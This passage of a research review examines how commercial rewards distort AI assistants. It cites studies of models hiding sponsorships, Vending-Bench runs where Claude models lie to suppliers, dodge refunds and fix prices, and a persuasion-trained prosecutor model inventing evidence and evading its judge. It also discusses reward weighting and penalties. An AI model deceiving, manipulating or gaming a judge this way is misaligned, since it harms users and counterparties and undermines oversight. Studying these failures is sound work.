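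Wu and colleagues found that the models misled by omission, leaving out the sponsorship far more often than the price. They found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. Claude was the most reluctant to recommend the more expensive flight but among the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. Across all the models, people who seemed well off were recommended the more expensive flight 64% of the time, compared with 49% for people who seemed poor.

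Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1% and 20%, but its size affected the recommendations less consistently than the user's wealth did. A model acting to earn money for the company should have responded to the difference in commission. The pattern fits models that follow a hint about whom to favour, although some recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could barely increase the rate.

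Instructions could also reduce the problem, though unreliably. Most models recommended the sponsor less often when told to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Companies that write such a prompt therefore need to test it on the model they use.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the more expensive flight 47% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, these rates fell to 1% and 0%, respectively. This remedy requires the user to suspect a problem, and it is unlikely to help someone in debt who doesn't know what a payday lender charges. Both OpenAI models mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 trials, though this keyword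 count also includes occasional warnings against them.

The replication also shows how easily such percentages can change. In one early run, the model that graded the replies used up its output limit on reasoning and returned no verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%. GPT-4o's final rate was 45%, well below the roughly 71% implied by the original study, possibly because OpenAI had changed the model in between.

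### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five current models. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted.

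| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

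Placement alone made little difference, while persuasion in the conversation nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the answer. The results also suggest that labels would be poor protection if ads entered the answer, because the share fell only from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Few people noticed the steering, so OpenAI's report in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust would be weak evidence that its answers were free of steering.

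The harm to these readers was probably small. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. Readers who had been persuaded were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After they learned which books the system had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. With the flights, by contrast, the user would have lost hundreds of dollars.

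### Steering from outside the model

A company can influence a model's recommendations without giving the model a commercial goal. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents that shop on a user's behalf in a simulated store. Without sponsored listings, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting bought the best product every time. When the store placed its preferred products near the top of the search results, labelled as sponsored, the model did so only 63.3% of the time. One inferior product went from no purchases in 60 attempts to 48 after the store moved it into a sponsored slot.

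A platform can also choose which questions the assistant asks. A shopper for headphones may care most about comfort, but if the platform earns more from a pair with a long battery life, its assistant can ask how many hours a day she listens. She answers truthfully, and a separate recommender program suggests the long-lasting pair based on the evidence it has. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this arrangement with simulated shoppers and a recommender that receives no information about sponsors. An auditor who inspected only the recommender's training and prompt would find nothing wrong, so an audit has to cover the rest of the product too.

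### Running a vending machine for profit

In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, answers complaints and negotiates by email with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, each run starts with $500 and is scored only on the final bank balance. The published score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

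Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did very well, partly by cheating customers and suppliers. The website Claude World quotes the model's end-of-year review, which listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes. The model also falsely told a supplier that it bought from no one else, and got a 40% price cut. In a version with several competing machines, it organised a price-fixing cartel.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and gave up the other tactics. Some of those tactics returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it invented a competing quote to bargain with a supplier and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Claude Opus 5 then set a record with an average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*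 says it made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Some press accounts merge Opus 5's solo record with a separate contest against other models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000.

These results don't show that Anthropic trained its models on profit, because the goal came from the task. A model that has learned to follow instructions and was trained on a lot of writing about business could behave this way without receiving a reward for sales. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied, by contrast, had a profit reward and no prompt. Prices were high in both cases, so the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the goal came from training or from a prompt.

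Several Claude models had the same task, but some cheated much more than others, which suggests that training still affected how far each would go for a goal somebody else had set. A fairer test of the models' own inclinations would keep the simulation but tell the model to treat customers and suppliers honestly, and deduct unpaid refunds from its score. If the model still withheld refunds, a learned preference for profit would become a more likely explanation. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation, and they may have treated the lies as bluffs in a game.

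### Written rules and measured compliance

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should handle commercial goals. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment called "No other objectives", under which the model should act for the user's benefit and not pursue revenue for OpenAI. The newest version of the Spec also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. The Spec says the model may point out that a user could later regret an angry email, but should leave the decision to the user. Similarly, the model would tell the bakery owner about the rent and then help with the plan she chooses.

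Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on describing a good character than on rules. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a caring friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them. It also says Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing or advising people, but should consider the legal, financial and reputational damage its own conduct could cause the company.

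OpenAI and Anthropic differ on sponsored content mostly in their business policies. OpenAI sells ads and keeps them outside the answer, while Hitzig notes that Anthropic says it will never run ads on Claude. Neither policy prevents a travel site from paying to use either company's model and adding its own sponsors to the prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks such a customer's instructions above the user's but below OpenAI's own rules. Anthropic's constitution lets business customers restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against them. Whether recommending a flight at twice the price turns Claude against the user is a matter of judgement, and may depend on whether the user knows the site earns a commission.

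OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Spec as a whole. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short conversations to test 225 provisions. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement is to be expected, because OpenAI had revised the Spec since training the older models.

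Those figures are weak evidence about commercial goals. Guo and Wolfe publish no separate score for advertising, engagement or OpenAI's own revenue, and with fewer than three conversations per provision on average, such a score would be unreliable. The conversations are also simple and everyday, with no attempt to trick the model. The flight-booking experiments are more relevant, but they tested business customers' prompts rather than OpenAI's ads, and they used a Claude model released before Anthropic published the constitution.

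Both documents also mainly govern what a model does, so a company can comply with them and still choose a bad training reward. If OpenAI trained on ad revenue, the model might recommend new laptops slightly too often without "pursuing" revenue in any single reply. A grader who read the replies one at a time would probably mark nearly all of them as compliant. Somebody would have to compare thousands of answers from before and after training to detect the change.

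## Giving human values more weight

Published rules affect a model's behaviour only as far as training makes the model follow them. A company can go further by measuring some human value, such as honesty, and using that measurement when it trains or selects models. The fifth premise is that this reduces the conflict at some commercial cost, which matters only if behaviour improves.

### Adding values to the reward

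The simplest design adds two scores together:

reward = R + λV

Here R and V are the commercial and human-values scores from the bakery example, and λ is the objective weight on V. The warm honest answer gets a higher reward than the flattering one once

0.60 + 0.95λ > 0.75 + 0.30λ

which means once λ exceeds 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23.

Even a smaller weight helps if the chatbot rarely flattered before training, because the drift penalty discourages changes from its original behaviour. With a weak drift penalty (β = 0.02) and no weight on V, the bakery chatbot flattered 90% of the time after training. Raising the weight λ to 0.1 reduced this to 26%, and raising it to 0.2 reduced it to about 1%.

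The right weight depends on the scale of R. If engineers switch to a reward model whose scores are twice as far apart, the threshold doubles to 0.46, and a λ of 0.3, which used to be safe, is now too low. Because the total is a sum, enough approval can also make up for any fault. With λ at 0.5, the flattering answer wins again if its R rises above 0.925.

### A floor under V

The company can instead set a minimum for V and let training raise R as far as that minimum allows:

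maximise R, subject to V ≥ 0.8

If the floor applies to every answer, it excludes the flattering one however high its R is, and the chatbot gives the warm answer. Enforcing a rule on each of millions of replies is difficult, so developers usually constrain the average. In Safe RLHF, a method that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, one model scores helpfulness, another scores harm, and training keeps the average harm below a limit. The equivalent for a floor is to train on

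reward = R + λ(V − 0.8)

where λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. If the average V is below 0.8, the algorithm raises λ, and if it is above, the algorithm lowers λ, though never below zero. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same adjustment for harm: when the average exceeds the limit, harm counts for more in the next update. The company chooses the floor, which people can discuss in terms of behaviour, and the algorithm finds the weight.

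A minimum on average V still permits a lot of flattery. A chatbot that gives the warm answer 77% of the time and the flattering one 23% of the time has an average V of 0.80. Flattery earns more R, so training moves towards that mixture. With β at 0.02, λ settles at about 0.10, and the company meets its target while nearly one user in four gets flattered. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes newer methods that tighten the constraint. One requires high statistical confidence that the limit holds, and another constrains the whole distribution of harm. These methods need more computing resources than ordinary RLHF. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that even Safe RLHF requires training three models, which takes a lot of memory and computing.

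Shapira and colleagues propose a constraint tied to the model's starting behaviour: training must not make it agree with users' mistakes more often than it did before. They prove that the smallest change that achieves this is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing reply to a given prompt. In the notation used here, the amount is

λ = β · log(average of exp(R/β) over agreeing replies / average of exp(R/β) over the others)

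or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If flattery counts as agreement in the bakery example, the deduction is 0.18 when β is 0.02. Flattery then stays at its original 0.1% instead of rising to 90%, and training still moves the chatbot from plain answers to warm ones. Shapira and colleagues did not test their deduction in training, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy.

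### A veto before release

A company can also leave the reward alone and apply its values when it chooses a model:

release the candidate with the highest R among those with V ≥ 0.8

OpenAI had several such checks in April 2025 but none for sycophancy, so the flattering update passed. A veto takes relatively few resources and works even when nobody knows how to turn the value into a reward. But a company can only use it to choose among the models that training has produced. If training rewards flattery, every candidate may fail, and the company must then retrain, delay the release or lower its standard.

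Repeated testing weakens a veto. Suppose a flattering model has a 10% chance of passing a noisy test. If a company tests ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Choosing the model with the highest R among those that pass then favors flattering models further, because flattery raises R.

### Meta's Love reactions

Meta has published an experiment that comes close to varying λ in a live product. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained versions of Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart.

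Hearts fit the definition of a commercial signal because Meta chose them partly for their link with retention. When the share of hearts in a new user's feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%, and both results are only correlations.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a user would leave a heart. They combined it with two reward models based on paid annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts. The researchers then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters by repeatedly drawing four replies to a prompt and having the model learn from the best one, with a penalty for drift.

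Three versions differed only in the weight on hearts (the Love weight), which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
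| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is well beyond what chance would likely produce. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% range from under 1% to about 19%. Hearts per million replies rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 for the smaller gain and 1,280 for the larger.

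Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of such a score mean little, because only differences between scores affect the model's predictions. Taken at face value, a difference of 0.07 means that the helpfulness model gives the original version's reply about a 52% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 0.25 means about 56%. So the loss was fairly small even at the highest weight. Safety got slightly worse at the lower weight and did not worsen further as the weight rose. Without the number of test prompts, it is hard to tell how much of that change was due to chance. The paper's results contradict its introduction, which says that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

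The change in style was easier to see. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight therefore learned to end conversations needlessly. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then did so again after each further message.

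The user and the company both have reason to dislike those goodbyes, which cut short a conversation the user may want to continue. A less noticeable weakness of the reward is that the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

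### What a lower commercial weight gives up

Tripling the weights on helpfulness and safety is much the same as cutting the Love weight from 0.3 to 0.1, because a training mixture depends on the ratio of its weights. The exception is how the weights interact with the drift penalty. Meta's figures therefore show what the company gives up when values count for more, if they are read from the higher Love weight to the lower.

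Lowering the commercial signal's weight from 0.3 to 0.1 loses about 14% of the hearts. It recovers 0.18 of the 0.25 points of helpfulness and removes the repetitive goodbyes, but doesn't improve safety. Lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0 loses another 9% of the hearts, recovers the remaining 0.07 points and reduces unsafe replies from 12.8% to 11.4%.

These figures compare three models trained from the same starting point. A model that has already learned to seek hearts might keep some of that behavior after engineers change the reward weights. The experiment also didn't measure well-being, so it can't show whether fewer hearts left anyone better off. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A rating for general helpfulness may miss much of what matters in those conversations.

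As a next step, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, though they did not test this. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user is leaving but not when she has just said hello.

### A prosecutor rewarded for persuasion

Love reactions put mild pressure on the truth. Wei and colleagues studied much stronger pressure and then compared several ways of reducing the damage.

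The researchers used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played a juror and, after each of three speeches, gave the probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Because the evidence was fixed, a judge model could check the speeches for invented facts. Training lasted 100 steps, and they kept back 100 cases for testing.

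A stubborn juror began with a 10% estimate of the probability of guilt. Before training, the smaller prosecutor (4 billion parameters) raised that estimate by 49 percentage points on average. After training, it raised it by 86 points, close to the maximum of 90. The 8-billion-parameter prosecutor's average increase went from 37 points to 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained model invented a handwritten confession and footage from a pub's surveillance camera, even though the trial took place no later than 1913.

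Lying worked so well partly because the juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented exhibit carried no risk. Real jurors would probably be less trusting. The smaller model also lied more to the stubborn juror, inventing evidence in nearly every game by the end of training, compared with 73% of games against a juror who began at 50%.

Across 8,800 games, after allowing for the strength of each case, logical argument was among the tactics most closely associated with large changes in belief, as were false information and misrepresentation. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training could reinforce any tactic that worked.

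### Guidance, examples, penalties and detection

Wei and colleagues classified 42 persuasive tactics as aligned or misaligned. The 11 misaligned tactics distort the facts, for instance by inventing evidence, or coerce the juror, for instance by dictating what probability of guilt to hold. The researchers then tested four remedies on both models.

The easiest method was guidance, a prompt that defined all the tactics and banned the misaligned ones. Before reinforcement learning, it reduced the number of misaligned tactics per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger. The researchers then added clean demonstrations, 614 games in which the prosecutor had used no misaligned tactic. With demonstrations from the model itself, the reductions were 19.2% and 27.2%, respectively. With demonstrations from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, they were 45.1% and 16.4%.

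Neither remedy held up well once training rewarded persuasion alone. The models quickly went back to misaligned tactics, though those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better than the rest. In one game, the prosecutor listed the forbidden tactics in its reasoning and promised to avoid them, but its speech then quoted a letter that didn't exist.

Penalties worked better because they changed the reward itself:

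reward = rise in belief + formatting bonus − 0.3 × (number of misaligned tactics used)

This is a weighted sum in which V is the number of violations. An invented exhibit increases the reward only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3.

| Training with penalties, 200 steps | Misaligned tactics per game (smaller / larger model) | Persuasion (smaller / larger model) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% |
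| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% |

Without penalties or guidance, training had raised persuasion by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger. The penalty therefore removed well over half of the improvement in most cases, but the models still became more persuasive. In the stolen bag case, a model trained with demonstrations and penalties relied on what the constable had actually found, and the juror put the probability of guilt at 82% after two speeches. This is one example chosen by the researchers, but it shows that persuading the juror didn't always require inventing evidence.

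Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, and distortion was harder to remove. The formula may be part of the reason, because it penalizes each type of tactic only once per game. After the first invented exhibit, inventing more adds no further penalty.

The last remedy trained models to recognise fabrications. It addressed a real weakness, because models became worse at recognising their own fabrications during persuasion training. The extra training taught them to identify fabricated claims almost perfectly, but evidently not to avoid making them, since they used misaligned tactics about as often as models without it. Penalties greatly reduced misaligned tactics but did not significantly improve detection.

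These results support the first half of the fifth premise, provided the extra weight applies to the behaviour that the commercial reward encourages. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, general safety data did little to reduce harmful replies, even when it made up most of the training examples. Wei and colleagues penalised the same tactics that persuasion training had reinforced. They found a similar pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters, but they did not test larger models or human jurors.

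### V is also a proxy

A score for honesty is an imperfect measure of honesty, just as a thumbs-up is an imperfect measure of welfare. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared five automatic measures of deception with the judgements of 20 people who rated 60 dialogues. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.79. The highest was for belief misalignment, which measures how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth. A correlation of 0.79 accounts for about 62% of the variation in people's ratings, which leaves considerable room for training to improve the score without making the model more honest.

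Abdulhai and colleagues used this measure to train a simulated seller who tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Belief misalignment fell from 0.49 for the standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions, to 0.11 for the version trained against deception. The seller's success score also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40.

The lower score may come from the training method rather than from training for honesty, because a version trained only to succeed also scored 0.40. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues reduced belief misalignment to 0.25 and kept the success score at 0.52. The scores vary so much between conversations that small differences mean little.

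Just telling a model to be truthful had mixed results. With that instruction, belief misalignment fell from 0.48 to 0.33 for a Gemma model but rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Abdulhai and colleagues used the human ratings to choose a measure but report none for the retrained seller, so they can't say whether people would also find it more honest.

### Faults that a judge misses

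A penalty discourages only the faults that the judge detects. Suppose a judge detects 95% of invented exhibits but only 40% of slight distortions, and each fault of either kind raises the juror's belief by 0.2. If each detected fault is penalized by 0.3, the average penalty for an invented exhibit is 0.285, which leaves a net loss of 0.085. The average penalty for a slight distortion is 0.12, which leaves a net gain of 0.08. Training would then replace inventions with distortions, and the number of faults the judge detects would fall faster than the actual dishonesty.

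Williams and colleagues had a similar problem with a filter that stopped a chatbot from lying about bookings but often missed it steering customers away from a broken tool. Shapira and colleagues expect the same problem with sycophancy. A reply can endorse a mistake through what it emphasises or leaves out, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality, so a model could learn to agree in ways that a detector misses.

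In the trial experiments, the same model imposed the penalties and measured the results. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Some of those games came from models trained with penalties, where a hidden fault should appear. But 30 games is a small sample, and people who see a verdict before giving their own may be inclined to accept it. A stronger test would use a different judge, or people who hadn't seen the verdicts, and would look specifically for tactics that became more common after the penalty.

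### Whose values count

Someone has to decide what V rewards. The 31 tactics that Wei and colleagues classify as aligned include appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, playing on existing beliefs, and creating a sense of shortage. A consumer protection agency might ban some of these in a sales conversation. A model could avoid their penalty entirely and still tell shoppers that a book is about to sell out, as long as the claim was true.

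The Love experiment raises the same problem, because it is debatable which of its rewards represents human values. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of ordinary users, whose reactions are a more authentic signal. On that view, a higher Love weight gives people's own values more influence. The argument is reasonable for tone, where users are the best judges of what they like, but much weaker for facts, because the Love reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones.

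The choice of raters can also change the result. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they tend to prefer answers that match their own mistakes. This has not yet been tested. Thumbs-ups and hearts always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Independent raters should avoid this bias, but they know less about what that person needed.

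The choice is unavoidable when a reply affects someone other than the user. Suppose the bakery owner wants help asking her husband to sign the loan. A one-sided script scores 0.9 for her and 0.2 for him, while a balanced script that includes the risks scores 0.7 for her and 0.8 for him. The balanced script scores higher on V only if his interests make up more than a quarter of it.

### Does safety training make models less capable?

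Companies might hesitate to give values more weight if doing so made their models worse at other tasks. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax or a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, so there is no tax if performance stays the same or improves.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effect of safety training on three open models with 32 billion parameters, all trained to reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. One set of examples paired harmful questions with a short, fixed line of thought and an immediate refusal. The other contained long reasoning about safety. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, then the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

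| Model | Before safety training | Short refusals | Long safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6% / 60.4% | 35.4% / 0.8% | 51.5% / 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 55.6% / 50.7% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 54.6% / 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5% / 29.5% | 34.9% / 1.2% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

The short refusals made all three models much safer but much worse at science. Averaged over GPQA and two mathematics tests, s1.1's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the model it came from, which had no special training in reasoning. Training on 1,000 examples with almost no reasoning probably taught s1.1 to reason less on every task.

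Safety examples with long reasoning usually reduced accuracy less, but they also improved safety less. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by only one percentage point, and its rate of harmful answers fell by less than nine points. Huang and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell so little because the examples came from a closely related model and resembled the DeepSeek model's usual way of writing. LIMO's accuracy fell by eight points, and it became no safer.

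Later work has focused on reducing the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, including better safety data and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* aims to make a model safer without loss of general ability. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally uses rewards that a program can verify. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the tax inevitable and notes that earlier remedies still left a slight loss. The large differences between Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the tax depends mostly on the training data and method.

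All of this concerns training a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is only one human value and seldom the one that conflicts with getting a thumbs-up. An honest answer to the bakery question takes more reasoning than praise does, because the chatbot has to work out how long the savings will last. In Meta's experiment, giving hearts less weight raised the helpfulness score, whose training data included reasoning and following instructions. For conflicts like these, giving human values more weight could make a model more capable.

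## What more weight on values does to commercial results

Giving values more weight often lowers a commercial signal at first, as happened when Meta reduced the weight of Love reactions. Whether revenue also falls depends partly on how long the company waits before measuring it.

### A week, a year and a subscriber's lifetime

Suppose a chatbot company earns 1 unit of revenue a month from each subscriber, and 95% of subscribers renew each month. Then

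lifetime revenue = monthly revenue / (1 − monthly retention)

which comes to 1/0.05, or 20 units. An invented change, such as a more flattering tone that helps to sell extras, raises monthly revenue per subscriber by 5% but cuts retention to 94%. Lifetime revenue falls to 1.05/0.06, or 17.5 units.

A one-week test would show a gain, because few subscribers would have had time to cancel. For the first five months, a group of subscribers with the change would bring in more revenue each month than a comparison group without it. The group with the change would fall behind in monthly revenue in the sixth month and in total revenue in the twelfth. A drop in retention from 95% to 94.75% would be enough to cancel the whole gain. To detect a drop that small reliably, the company would need about 122,000 subscribers in each group for a month.

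The same calculation can also support choices that benefit users. If a more honest model reduces the company's monthly revenue by 5%, the company breaks even over time if monthly retention rises from 95% to 95.25%.

These totals treat money earned two years from now as equal to money earned today. If the company discounts future revenue by 1% a month, the flattering change still loses 10% of a subscriber's value. It would prefer the change only if it discounted by more than 15% a month. An established firm has no reason to discount that steeply, but a start-up that must show growth before its next round of funding might.

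The example assumes that subscribers eventually leave a product that serves them badly. If they enjoy the flattery for years instead, revenue and retention both rise, and honesty appears to lose more revenue the longer the company waits. The formula doesn't show which case is more common, so answering that requires evidence from real products.

### How many ads to show

Google ran some of the earliest long-term experiments on this question, using the ads beside its search results. Someone who clicks on a few useless ads learns to ignore the rest, so Google gets fewer clicks later. An ordinary A/B test does not separate this slow learning from the immediate effect of showing more ads.

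Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated the two by showing both groups the same ads after a test that usually lasted about three months. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned during the test. They also tracked this learning as it happened by comparing people who had seen the new ads for weeks with people who saw them for a single day.

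In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) report that people became more willing to click on ads when earlier ads had been relevant and led to good pages, and less willing when they hadn't. The effect was strong on smartphones, so Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about 50% over two years. The paper reports that this was good for both users and the business, but gives no revenue figure.

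Facebook's users seem to care much less about the number of ads. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 1,810 US Facebook users and used a browser extension to hide most of the ads from some of them. Those users saw 82% fewer ads but spent only 6% more time on the site over six weeks. The effect on use was still small after 19 weeks.

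The researchers compare this with *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024), which reports a nine-year experiment on a random 0.5% of Facebook users. Its results imply that 1% fewer ads per post raises time spent by about 0.09%. At that rate, halving the ads per post would raise time spent by about 7%, and people would still see 47% fewer ads in total. Facebook would lose a lot of money unless each remaining ad earned nearly twice as much.

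The quality of the ads mattered more than their number. In another part of the experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the number of ads the same but replaced each person's ads with ones chosen for somebody else. In the long run, those people spent 13% less time on Facebook. So both companies have a commercial reason to show relevant ads, but Google's evidence that fewer ads can pay doesn't apply to Facebook.

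A searcher can also tell within seconds of clicking that an ad was useless, but the bakery owner may need months to find out that her chatbot's praise was worthless. The kind of learning Google measured protects people best against faults they notice quickly.

### Quality signals in feeds

Social media companies have tested a closer equivalent of adding V to a reward. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Most platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, but many add quality scores, which rate a post as informative or as clickbait, for example, regardless of who is reading it.

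Abandoning predicted engagement altogether is expensive. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly newest-first feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over the next three months. Adding quality to the ranking looks much cheaper, and in several cases the early result and the later one point in opposite directions:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
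| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality scores for a random group of users | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranks by watch time as well as clicks, from 2012 | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |

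Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. YouTube might well have decided against demoting the tabloid videos if it had judged by watch time after two weeks. The lifetime-revenue example involves a similar delay, but YouTube's occurred in a real product.

The evidence has weaknesses. Much of it comes from the companies' own statements or from leaked documents, and the published figures don't show how large the long-run gains were. Platforms may be more willing to discuss the quality scores that helped their business. In Facebook's experiment, the scores that mattered most targeted clickbait and pages that exist mainly to display ads, both of which readers soon notice for themselves.

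Asking users directly is less well tested. Five of the seven platforms already surveyed users with questions such as whether a post was worth their time. Several reported that at least one model trained to predict the answers was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. They also found that ranking changes rarely move broad measures such as well-being by more than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A platform can therefore profit from higher quality without measurably improving its users' well-being.

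### Facebook's 50 million hours

People often cite Facebook's changes of 2017 and 2018 as proof that a company can put well-being ahead of engagement and still prosper. Facebook (2018) told investors that it had reduced the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. This was roughly 5% of the total, according to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018). Across 1.4 billion daily users, the reduction was about two minutes per person per day.

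Revenue for the same quarter was a record, 47% higher than a year earlier, but Facebook also had 14% more daily users and was earning more from each ad. Nobody outside the company knows what revenue would have been with the extra 50 million hours. If it would have grown by 50%, for instance, the change cost Facebook hundreds of millions of dollars.

The drop in time spent on Facebook also came before the better-known change to the news feed, announced in January 2018, which favoured posts that start conversations. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* reports this order of events, and also that the number of daily users in the United States and Canada had just fallen for the first time.

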